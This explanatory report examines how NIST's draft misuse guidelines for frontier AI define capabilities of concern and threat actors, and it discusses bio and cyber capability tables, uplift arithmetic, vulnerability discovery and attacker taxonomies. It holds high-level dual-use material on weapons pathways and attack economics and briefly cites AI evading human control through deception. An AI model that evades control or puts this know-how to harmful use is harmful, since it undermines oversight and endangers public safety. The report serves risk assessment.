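# Capabilities of concern and threat actors in guidance on the misuse of frontier AI

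## What do misuse guidelines mean by a capability of concern and a threat actor?

Misuse guidelines for frontier AI are recommendations on how developers of the most capable AI models can foresee, measure and limit the deliberate use of those models to cause harm. They cover both the model abilities that could do serious damage, usually called "capabilities of concern", and those who might use these abilities, usually called "threat actors".

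Neither "capability of concern" nor "threat actor" has a settled meaning. The closest thing to an official source is AI 800-1, a set of voluntary guidelines for developers written by the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. It has two public drafts, both titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first draft (2024) has a glossary entry for "capability of concern", but the second (2025), published six months later, does not. Neither draft has an entry for "threat actor".

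### The basic concepts

Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, so it excludes accidents. In the 2025 draft, NIST added that risk combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. A model that helps thousands of fraudsters steal small sums could therefore carry as much misuse risk as one that gives a single group a slim chance of blacking out a city. NIST also stressed in both drafts that the risk depends on what malicious people want, what resources they have and how well society defends itself, as well as on the model.

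An ability is dual-use when it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Madhu Sehwag of the testing company Scale AI gives the example of a chemist who could follow the same synthesis process to make a good material or a bad one. Scale gave about 30 frontier models 600 chemistry questions that were ambiguous in this way. In most cases the models answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use. Sehwag found this surprising, but it is hard to tell from the text of such a question who is asking.

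NIST took the term "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked five days after the second draft appeared. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can apply to many tasks. Under the order it is dual-use if it has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A model that someone could easily modify to perform well at such tasks also qualifies. The order gives these examples:

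- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- permitting the evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards make no difference to the classification. A model that refuses dangerous requests still qualifies if the ability is there underneath.

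Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with a model than without it. If 10 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise without an AI model, and 40 out of 100 complete it with one, the uplift is 30 more successes per 100 novices. NIST uses the term "uplift study" for research that measures this by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. If 38 of those novices would have completed the exercise with a free model that anyone can download, the new model adds only two successes per hundred, so its marginal risk is small even though its uplift over no AI is large. In 2024, NIST advised developers to compare a model's help with the alternatives available to the same actor. In 2025, it named this idea marginal risk and limited the whole document to it.

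A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards or to a pause. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security around any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. In 2024 NIST recommended something slightly different, a *risk* threshold for each threat profile, meaning a level of misuse risk that the developer would not accept. Evaluators can test an ability directly, but to quantify the risk they also have to estimate who will try to misuse the model and how often. In 2025 NIST replaced the risk thresholds with advice to match anticipated capabilities to suitable mitigations.

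### The definition of July 2024

In its first draft, NIST defined a capability of concern as one that "poses a risk of enabling malicious behavior" that "would cause serious harm to ...". NIST uses "public safety" as shorthand that includes national security, economic security and public health. It sets no numerical threshold for "serious", and the harms it considers range from a novel biological weapon to non-consensual sexual images of real people.

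Under NIST's Practice 1.1, a developer should keep a list of threat profiles covering the significant ways malicious people might misuse the model. Each profile should specify the relevant capabilities of concern, the actors who might use them to cause harm, and the malicious tasks those actors might accomplish with the model.

The developer estimates the impact of each of these profiles, judges how often someone might attempt it, and sets a risk threshold for it. Testers later play the attacker in red-team exercises, and NIST advised developers to compare the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant threat actor. A developer that has the wrong actor in mind will therefore set the wrong threshold and hire the wrong testers to check it.

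Readers have to infer what a threat actor is from how NIST uses the phrase. In the 2024 practice on model theft, actors differ in "resources, motivations, tactics, and sophistication", and can include company insiders. In 2025, NIST told developers to consider actors' motivation, willingness and capacity to do harm, and how many of them there may be. It also added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse that sorts actors into categories. This helps, but a list of categories doesn't give readers a rule for deciding who counts as a threat actor.

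The term "threat actor" also covers both people who misuse a model they have ordinary access to and people who break in and steal one. In a footnote to the second draft, NIST called these two acts "unauthorized use" and "unauthorized access", but both groups are still threat actors. The word "actors" alone often means cloud providers, auditors and other participants in the AI supply chain.

### What changed in January 2025

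The second draft followed comments from more than 70 experts. NIST's accompanying announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists five main updates, including an emphasis on marginal risk and new appendices on particular domains. The removal of "capability of concern" from the glossary is not among them, and the announcement gives no reason for it.

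In its 2024 glossary, NIST defined model theft as unauthorised access to information that helps someone recreate a model "or its capabilities of concern". In the 2025 entry, NIST replaced that term with "capabilities that may introduce misuse risk". The new phrase is looser, because the old term's definition at least required serious harm to public safety.

"Threat profile", on the other hand, gained an entry of its own. According to NIST it consists of:

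- the malicious task or tasks that the threat actor might accomplish using the model;
- the actor or actors who might use the model to cause this type of harm;
- the way or ways in which they could use the model for the task;
- the mechanism or mechanisms by which this could cause harm.

This definition does not use the word "capability". In Practice 1.2 of the same draft, however, NIST told developers to identify the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself. A profile that named none of the model's abilities could therefore be complete under the glossary definition but not under Practice 1.2.

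The chain of tasks is probably the most useful addition. NIST reasoned that harm to public safety often requires someone to complete a series of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. The rest may need premises, equipment or a means of distribution. A profile that sets out the chain therefore shows which tasks the model could help with, and where an attacker would still get stuck.

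### Why each term needs the other

The 2024 definition can only be applied with a particular actor in mind, although its wording suggests that being "of concern" is a property of the model. Whether an ability enables malicious behaviour depends on what the malicious person could already do. For example, a model that can explain why a laboratory procedure failed and how to fix it adds almost nothing to a state weapons programme with its own scientists, but it might give a small group without a trained biologist the one thing it lacked. The ability is therefore a much more serious concern when the actor is the small group.

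The definition of a threat actor also depends on the definition of a capability of concern. In the first draft, a threat profile's actor is whoever might use the capabilities of concern to cause harm. Many people would like to do harm, but only those whom the model would help belong on the developer's list, and nobody can identify them before deciding what the model can do. Since a capability counts if some actor could do serious harm with it, each term is defined by reference to the other.

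NIST changed the order of work between the drafts, but this does not solve the problem. In the 2024 draft, developers write threat profiles before estimating the model's capabilities, whereas in the 2025 draft they forecast capabilities first and base the profiles on that forecast. But the forecast is supposed to cover capabilities "that may present misuse risk", and developers can't identify those without already having some misuser in mind.

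This circularity is not a logical error ("buyer" and "seller" also depend on each other), and there are ways to break it. One is to fix the actor by convention. In the first example in the Executive Order, the ability counts because non-experts gain from it. The label then holds only for non-experts, which is easy to forget once the capability is listed by itself. Another way is to argue that some abilities are so dangerous that they are of concern whoever the actor is. That seems right for a model that could carry out a devastating attack from start to finish on request. If an ability helps with only one or two steps of an attack, it still matters who can carry out the other steps. A developer cannot sensibly list dangerous abilities and dangerous people separately and expect the two lists to fit together.

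### One capability, two threat profiles

In a footnote to the second draft, NIST noted that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated vulnerability discovery differently, and that these would be distinct threat profiles. Vulnerability discovery means finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. NIST did not fill in the profiles, so the entries below only illustrate how the four parts of a profile might look.

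| Part of the profile | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious task | Break into many weakly defended companies and extort money | Gain lasting, hidden access to a few well-defended networks |
| Actor | A small team that wants quick profit and has few specialists | An intelligence service with skilled staff, money and patience |
| Way of using the model | Search for flaws cheaply and in bulk | Search at length for an unknown flaw in one chosen product |
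| Mechanism of harm | Ransom payments and interrupted services | Espionage, or sabotage in a later crisis |

The same capability appears in both columns, but a test that suits one profile could miss the risk from the other. For the criminal group, evaluators would want to measure how many ordinary flaws the model finds per dollar. For the state, they would do better to test whether the model ever finds a flaw that skilled people have overlooked. A model might do well on the first test and fail the second. Marginal risk also differs, because the state already employs people who can do much of this work and the criminal group may not.

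After finding the flaw, the group must still get into the network, avoid detection and collect the money. A complete profile would show how much the model helps with each of those steps.

### History and status of the drafts

NIST announced the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). It released the second on 15 January 2025, with comments due by 15 March.

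The second draft appears to be neither final nor superseded as of December 2026, though the evidence is mostly an absence of later news. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, a timeline of the two consultations, has no entry after comments closed on 15 March 2025 and lists the status as "processing consultation". A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) called the guide an active initiative as of August 2025. Neither source confirms the draft's status in December.

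The institute behind the drafts has since changed its name twice. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) still used that name on 21 July 2026. On 22 September, President Trump announced that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). By 12 October, the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and in the title of NIST's page on the institute. The second change most likely followed the president's announcement.

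The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published on 8 November. It still issues guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a new CAISSI draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The draft overlaps with the material on uplift studies in AI 800-1, but judging by its title, it covers one kind of measurement and would add nothing to the 2025 draft on which capabilities and actors to measure.

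## What makes a model's capability one of concern?

Under NIST's 2024 definition, a capability is of concern if it risks enabling serious harm to public safety. That leaves open what kind of thing a capability is. In practice, lists of dangerous capabilities mix four kinds of entry:

- a harm domain, such as biology;
- a task, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed;
- a performance level, such as matching a trained virologist at that task;
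- an effect on people, such as letting novices complete laboratory work that they would otherwise fail.

NIST's definition of a dual-use model, taken from Executive Order 14110, mixes all four in one sentence, from high performance at risky tasks to a lower barrier to CBRN weapons for non-experts. A lower barrier is an effect that a model may have once it is good enough at other tasks, not a task it can be given.

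Each kind of entry on a list of capabilities calls for a different test. If the entry is just "biology", evaluators would probably write hundreds or thousands of questions across the field. For laboratory troubleshooting, they would show the model failed procedures and ask what went wrong. To learn whether the model matches an expert, they would also need to give the same problems to experts, with a decent incentive and their usual tools. To learn whether the model helps novices, they would need an uplift study.

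Comparing a model with experts and measuring its uplift to novices can give opposite results, because matching an expert is neither necessary nor sufficient for uplift. Suppose trained virologists correctly diagnose 60 out of 100 laboratory faults. A model that diagnoses 80 is above expert level, but it might help novices very little if they describe the faults badly or lack the manual skill to follow its advice. A model that diagnoses only 40 is below expert level, but it might help novices a great deal if they would diagnose almost none on their own.

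AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) concludes in its subtitle that frontier models lower barriers to biological weapons because they outperform human scientists at virology troubleshooting. The conclusion may well be right, but a comparison with scientists can't establish it. NIST advised organisations to check such task scores against uplift studies where possible, to see whether answers that experts rate highly also lead to success in practice.

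Any description of a model's effect on people also has to specify which people. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguished between two effects. AI systems may lower the barriers to entry by reducing the expertise someone needs, and they may raise the ceiling of harm by helping sophisticated actors develop more advanced threats. A study with novices could measure the first effect but would miss the second.

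### NIST's three use profiles

Table D.4, in the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, sorts seven categories of task into three "use profiles". The table below condenses it. "Agent" here means a pathogen, toxin or toxic chemical, and "in silico" means by computer.

| Task category | What the model would do | Use profile |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge integration | Review literature, combine sources, plan experiments | Mixed dual-use |
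| Laboratory assistance | Guide a person's laboratory work and troubleshoot it | High-impact dual-use |
| Laboratory automation | Operate specialised software, instruments or remote laboratories | High-impact dual-use |
| Agent acquisition and synthesis | Give information on obtaining or making an agent | High-impact dual-use |
| Design and in silico testing | Design agents and predict how they behave | High-impact dual-use |
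| Weaponisation and dissemination | Help turn an agent into a weapon and spread it | Predominantly harmful |
| Biosecurity circumvention | Help someone evade screening, detection or attribution | Predominantly harmful |

The sorting rule depends on how much legitimate use a capability has and how bad its misuse could be, although NIST did not set it out that way. A capability is predominantly harmful if its legitimate use is "very limited". A capability with many legitimate uses is high-impact if its potential for harm is serious, especially where an agent can spread from person to person, and mixed if there is only "some potential for misuse".

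A capability's label matters because NIST gives example access controls for each one. For mixed dual-use capabilities, a developer might verify who its users are and monitor them. High-impact capabilities may also merit proof that the user belongs to a suitable institution, and predominantly harmful ones may merit highly restricted access with continuous monitoring.

This rule does not depend on who the threat actor is. A capability has the same use profile whether a lone amateur or a state laboratory misuses it. The profile indicates roughly how much legitimate work a restriction would block, but not how much closer the capability brings anyone to causing harm.

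The table also does not set performance levels. Its "laboratory assistance" category would cover both a model that troubleshoots like an expert and one that gives confident but wrong advice. A developer can therefore use the table to decide what to test, but not which results should cause alarm. Companies' own capability thresholds are supposed to fill that gap.

#### A category that fits two profiles

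Even weaponisation and dissemination, the row that looks easiest to classify, includes a dual-use task. NIST listed under it the task of giving information on how an agent behaves in different environmental conditions, which epidemiologists and people who run hospital hygiene programmes need to know. The task therefore has significant legitimate uses and serious potential for harm, which makes it high-impact dual-use by NIST's rule. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) also lists the environmental stability of pathogens among the outcomes of dual-use research.

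NIST offered the table only as an example, and most of the row arguably has few innocent uses. Even so, the result depends on how broadly the category is drawn. A developer who restricts the whole row would block some public health work, while one who relaxes it would loosen control over help with spreading an agent. The obvious remedy is to sort individual tasks and keep the categories as headings.

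The same problem appears lower down the scale. NIST listed the development of new protocols under knowledge integration (mixed) and step-by-step laboratory instructions under laboratory assistance (high-impact). A single answer could easily fit both categories, which call for different access controls.

Another weakness is that the table's design row combines tasks of different difficulty. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), designing transmissible biological agents with current predictive models is more complicated than designing toxic molecules. A model that could do only the easier task would get the same label as one that could do both.

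### Tasks in isolation or along a pathway

Just before the table, NIST also concedes that its draft presents capabilities "as relatively standalone tasks", and that mapping them along the pathways in threat profiles may be more useful. That mapping would also show where a safeguard would help most.

Some arithmetic shows why this could matter. Imagine a project with three stages, and a group whose chances of getting through them are 10%, 50% and 50%. Its overall chance is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5%. A model that raises one of the 50% stages to 90% brings the total to 4.5%. A model that raises the 10% stage to 50% brings it to 12.5%. Tested in isolation, each model adds 40 percentage points on one task, but the second adds five times as much to the group's overall chance. (Real stages are not independent, and people can try again after a failure, so this only illustrates the principle.)

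The appendix also names three types of barrier that a pathway might contain. Technical barriers include hands-on knowledge that is hard to write down. Operational barriers include the need for equipment and money, and suppliers who screen their customers. Motivational barriers include the belief that the task is too difficult. NIST noted that the harm may be limited if someone overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones.

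Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also supported benchmarks built on a structure of tasks, so that evaluators could see whether a model guides users through the key elements of success. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which is more sceptical about the risk, argues that researchers need both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it before they can judge whether a model increases biological risk. Its view that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk is now too old to rely on, but its argument for a threat model does not depend on that view.

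Pannu and colleagues appear to disagree, arguing that evaluations should assess capabilities rather than specific pathogens or threat scenarios. Lists of pathogens are easy to follow, but they quickly become outdated and can create a false sense of security. On scenarios, Pannu and colleagues cite a National Academies panel that concluded it is futile to predict exactly how future terrorists or hostile states will misuse biology.

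This objection is strong against detailed scenarios but weaker against pathways. A developer doesn't need to guess who will attack, or with what, to know that an attacker must obtain an agent before spreading it. Broad stages like these probably hold across many plots. The difference in models also matters. Pannu and colleagues were writing about models trained on biological data, many of which do one narrow thing, whereas NIST's table covers general-purpose models that might help at nearly every stage.

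### Automation, attainment and accessibility

The cyber appendix has no equivalent of Table D.4. It starts from the ways in which a model could increase the scale or effectiveness of attacks, and NIST named three:

- Automation lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources, because the model does time-consuming work such as gathering public information about a target.
- Attainment makes each attack more likely to succeed, for instance because attackers can use more sophisticated techniques.
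- Accessibility lets more people carry out a given kind of attack, for instance because the model coaches non-experts through each phase.

These are all effects on attackers, and each corresponds to a quantity that someone could at least try to estimate. NIST described the relationship in words, but it amounts to a product:

successful attacks = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × success rate

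In NIST's worked example, a model fully automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's operation time. Each operation then takes 80% of the time it used to, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same time. If harm rises in proportion, it reaches 1.25 times the baseline, and the misuse risk due to the capability is the increase, 0.25 times the baseline.

Invented numbers can illustrate how attainment and accessibility combine with automation. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 50 successful attacks. If automation raises attempts to 12.5 each, the total becomes 62.5. If attainment instead raises the success rate to 8%, it becomes 80. If accessibility instead brings in 50 more attackers who are as busy and competent as the rest (which is doubtful), it becomes 75. These separate increases add up to 67.5 extra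 attacks, but a model that did all three would cause 100, because the effects multiply. A developer who assesses capabilities one at a time and adds up the results could therefore underestimate the total.

NIST warned that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The increase may be smaller if additional targets are harder to break into than earlier ones, or larger if cheaper attacks attract more attackers.

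The product also leaves out how much harm each successful attack does. It would not change if a capability made the worst attacks much worse without making any attack more frequent or more likely to succeed. NIST dealt separately with rare events that have very large consequences, suggesting multiplying their impact by how much the model increases their likelihood. It also recommended studying past disasters, noting that worms (programs that spread themselves between computers) caused several of the costliest cyberattacks in history.

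#### Looking for bottlenecks

NIST suggested deciding which capabilities deserve attention by looking for bottlenecks, the steps that currently hold back a particular group or type of attack. This is sensible because, under the formula for automation, the gain from automating a task depends on how much of the attacker's time it takes. Automating a task that takes 20% of that time allows 25% more attacks, compared with about 2% more for a task that takes 2%, however well the model does it.

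Price may be the main obstacle to attaining a capability. In January 2025, NIST inferred from grey-market prices that zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which the software's maker has no fix yet, were expensive to develop and out of reach for many attackers. Anyone using this argument today would need current prices.

Bottlenecks also differ between actors, as the earlier example of the criminal group and the state suggests. NIST pointed developers to existing catalogues of attackers' techniques, models of the stages of an attack and advisories on particular groups to help them locate these bottlenecks. It also mentioned the economics of crime. Some targets are safe today only because attacking them is not worth an expert's time, and cheap automation could change that.

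The search for bottlenecks has to be repeated, because removing one exposes the next. Models that work as agents may remove several at once. NIST therefore advised developers to consider groups of capabilities that could be combined to run a multi-step operation, as well as single high-value tasks.

### Vulnerability discovery as a worked case

Almost every list of cyber capabilities includes "vulnerability discovery", but the term is too broad to test. NIST's appendix gives four considerations that help narrow it: the difficulty of the target, the reliability the attacker needs, the tools that already exist and the defences the model would face.

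NIST noted that common flaws in websites differ significantly in difficulty and impact from flaws in hardened systems such as operating systems and firewalls. Even among difficult targets, a model's success at finding errors in how programs manage memory may be only weak evidence that it can find design flaws in the systems that control who can log in. Many evaluators use "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to find a hidden text. Because these puzzles are simpler than real software and are guaranteed to have a solution, NIST considered them suitable for comparing models with each other or with people, but not for estimating real-world ability directly.

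How reliable a model must be to help an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt, so the same success rate could be alarming in one setting and negligible in another. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. If an attacker can make 100 independent attempts unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. Against a closely monitored network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack, leaving the attacker with only a 5% chance of success. In an intermediate case, a person has to check whatever the model reports. If 5% of the reported flaws are real, that person will examine 20 reports on average for each real flaw, and whether the model is useful then depends on the cost of that labour.

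How much a model's capability adds to the risk depends on what attackers can already do with existing tools. They have software that scans websites for common flaws, so a model that finds 90% of those flaws could add very little. The risk could rise a lot if a model finds only a few previously unknown flaws in firewalls, since few attackers can buy or build a comparable tool.

Defences are the hardest of the four to apply here, because someone searching for flaws may not meet any. They can download a program and examine it at leisure, and intrusion detection only matters when they use what they find against somebody else's system. The more important defence is to find and fix flaws first, which defenders can do with the same model. NIST suggested giving verified organisations early access for this purpose, but it also warned that organisations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems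 can no longer receive them.

A useful entry in a list of capabilities of concern might read "finds unknown flaws in widely used network software, with few enough false reports for a small team to check, at a lower cost than buying such flaws". The wording is clumsy, but evaluators could design a test from it. Unlike "vulnerability discovery", it covers the task, the performance level and the people who would benefit.

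NIST's use profiles would be little help in deciding which capabilities are of concern. NIST says that most cyber capabilities are dual-use in some sense, so nearly all of them would fall in the high-impact row.

### Scholarly lists for biological AI models

NIST limited Table D.4 to general-purpose models. Other researchers have drawn up lists for biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures instead of mainly from text.

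In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu and colleagues took their categories from a US government policy of May 2024 on hazardous life-science research, reasoning that scientists had spent years deciding which experiments deserve scrutiny. They list 13 research outcomes, each with examples of AI capabilities that could contribute to it. Nine belong to Category 1, dual-use research of concern, which includes making a toxin more toxic or a pathogen harder to detect. Four belong to Category 2, which covers pathogens with pandemic potential.

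Evaluators should prioritise capabilities by the scale of the possible harm and test for Category 2 first, because a disease that spreads between people can, unlike a toxin, grow without limit. The paper gives no scores. It describes the capabilities as generic and leaves others to turn them into standard tests with thresholds. The list was mostly a forecast, since only one of its examples, the generation of viral variants that evade immunity, was considered fully realised and scientifically validated at the time of writing.

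In May 2025 an executive order directed that the 2024 policy behind the list be revised or replaced. No new version had appeared when Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. The 13 outcomes remain as dangerous as before, but a developer can no longer simply cite government policy as the reason for choosing them.

The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), by the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, takes a different approach by rating existing tools. The team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties. It found 1,131 tools: 890 through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through a targeted search. It then shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier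 and chose 57 of these for assessment, aiming to cover different tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives each of 57 tools a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. According to Hanke and colleagues, the capability score ranges from "very low" to "critical" and depends partly on which properties of a pathogen the tool could help to alter. The index rates 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they warrant a case-by-case follow-up. It recommends no immediate action for the other 29. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source and so cannot be recalled.

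The 13 Red tools are 23% of a group that the researchers selected for being advanced. They did not score the other 1,074 tools, so the figure does not mean that 23% of all biological AI tools are dangerous. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the index does not disclose which tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues noted in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. There may be good security reasons for not naming the tools.

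The index is also more a list of priorities than of capabilities. Its score includes availability, so a tool could presumably move up when its developer publishes the code, even though its abilities haven't changed. That is reasonable for a funder or regulator deciding where to look first. But for someone who wants to know which abilities are of concern, the capability ratings alone are a better guide than the composite score.

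Hanke and colleagues compared these lists with a further one from RAND, which names five viral properties that AI might help to modify, including host range and environmental stability. They then proposed criteria for reviewing a biological model before anyone builds it. A review would start if developers can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. The risk rating would rise with:

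- the number and severity of the capabilities of concern;
- the likelihood that the model will have them;
- the range of pathogens to which they apply;
- the extent to which they exceed those of existing open models;
- the openness of the planned release.

These criteria are mostly qualitative, and the paper acknowledges that even experts may apply a phrase like "reasonably anticipated" differently. It recommends at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymised register of decisions that would let researchers measure how often reviewers agree. The trigger based on training data avoids some of this difficulty, because saying what is in a dataset takes less judgement than predicting what a model will be able to do.

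Predicting capabilities is at least feasible for a single-purpose model. It becomes harder when a general-purpose AI agent can choose and operate such models for its user, a combination the Frontier Model Forum examined. Zakaria likewise warned that integration could lower the barriers to misuse and that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries. A specialised tool that only experts can operate may deserve a low rating for novices today, but a much higher one once an agent can run it for them.

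## How are threat actors classified?

NIST never defined "threat actor", but it did sort threat actors into categories, as have several other organisations. Most of these schemes come from computer security, where defenders have long had to describe their attackers. An analyst can sort threat actors by identity (who they are and what they want), capacity (the people, money and time they can put into an attack) or behaviour (what they have done).

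A hypothetical actor makes the schemes easier to compare. Suppose a man has a biology degree and two years' experience of routine laboratory work. He acts alone, has $5,000 in savings and plenty of free time, and is no better with computers than the average office worker. He has never committed a crime, but he wants to kill many people with a biological agent and hopes an AI model will teach him what he does not know.

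### Sorting by identity

When one bank warns another about an attack, both need to use the same words for the attacker. *STIX Version 2.1* (2025), published by the technical standards body OASIS, contains a vocabulary for this. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for exchanging information about cyber threats. Analysts can use it to describe an attacker's type, role and sophistication.

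The 13 types of threat actor are activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation state, private sector, sensationalist, spy, terrorist and unknown. "Private sector" means businesses that sell attack tools and services. OASIS added it in draft corrections from April 2025, so older descriptions list 12 types.

The list defines sensationalists by their motive (notoriety), insiders by their position, and spies by what they do, so one person can easily fit two or three types. OASIS allows for this, giving the example of a disgruntled insider who is also a sensationalist. The overlap is harmless when the types are used as labels, but if a developer used them as headings for a list of threats, the same person could appear under several of them.

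The seven roles that describe an actor's part in an attack are agent, director, independent, infrastructure architect, infrastructure operator, malware author and sponsor. They are useful because an attack may involve several people. For example, an AI model that writes malware could take over the malware author's work, but the group would still need somebody to pay for the attack and somebody to run the servers.

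Sophistication has seven levels, which measure skill:

| Level | What the actor can do |
|---|---|
| None | Run tools without understanding them, but not attack a chosen target |
| Minimal | Use well-known scripts against known weaknesses |
| Intermediate | Use attack toolkits proficiently and plan how to apply them |
| Advanced | Build their own tools for attacking publicly known flaws |
| Expert | Attack unknown flaws as well, with tools written from scratch |
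| Innovator | Discover new flaws and invent new kinds of attack, typically in a well-funded team |
| Strategic | Plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or supply, as a state actor |

OASIS deliberately kept skill separate from resources, because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money and an unskilled one may have the resources of an organised crime ring. The top two skill levels blur this distinction, because innovators are typically well funded and strategic actors work for states. It is therefore hard to see how a gifted attacker with no money or colleagues could rank above "expert".

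AI agents cause a different problem for this scale, which is based on the assumption that people who understand more can do more. With a capable agent, someone who understands nothing about an attack might still be able to aim it at a chosen target. It therefore makes sense for misuse assessments to rate actors on what they could do without the model. An assessor who includes the model's help in the actor's skill level and then adds the model's uplift counts the same help twice.

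Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the STIX fields are mainly labels for sharing intelligence, not a graded scale for calibrating evaluations. For example, analysts often don't know who was responsible for an attack, so they can record the type as "unknown" and still share everything else. That label doesn't help a developer planning a test, who has to decide what sort of person the testers should imitate.

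In STIX, the biologist's role is "independent" and his sophistication is "none". His type is "terrorist" if he has a political cause. If he only hates people, no type fits him well, because STIX defines a "criminal" as someone who commits computer crimes, and an analyst would probably choose "unknown". None of the three fields records his biology degree, which is the main reason to worry about him more than about other hostile people with $5,000.

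### Sorting by capacity

The best-known scheme in AI security for classifying threat actors by capacity comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and describes the security an AI company would need to protect its models' weights (the parameters) from thieves at each level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of techniques and know-how.

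| Level | People | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | Well-known criminal hacking groups; also company insiders |
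| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, developed over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The great advantage of this scheme is that specific numbers, such as "ten professionals, several months and $1 million", make it easier to see whether two people agree than a term like "well-resourced", which they may understand very differently. The numbers are still rough expert judgements. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the study agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND described the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and some of the gaps are so wide that an operation costing $20,000 and one costing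 $900,000 could both count as OC3.

The levels classify operations, not the people behind them. A capable criminal group that attacks targets at random is working at OC2, even if it could manage OC3 when it cares about the result. The leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get the priority and resources of OC5. An analyst placing a group on the scale therefore has to judge both its resources and how much it wants the particular target.

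The budgets cover only the specific operation. As RAND noted, states build reusable tools and infrastructure, so another attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. A newcomer with $10 million would therefore be less capable than an intelligence agency that spends $10 million on one operation.

RAND acknowledged that it had simplified funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into a single scale, on which each level includes all the capacities of the levels below. This works well when actors who have more of one thing also have more of the others, but insiders are an exception. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a ten-person gang, but may already have access to the weights. RAND put both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. That makes the grouping useful for designing security,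 but it doesn't imply that the researcher and the gang are similar in other ways.

An actor's level also poorly predicts whether it can carry out some kinds of theft. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods feasible even for OC1, including social engineering (tricking employees into helping) and the use of exposed passwords. These methods rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so they require little skill.

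For misuse, the larger limitation is that the ability to steal a model differs from the ability to do harm with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly note that a stolen training method is worth little to a thief who lacks computing power, data and engineers, unless the thief sells it to someone who has them. Many people who misuse a model don't need to steal anything, because they can open an account.

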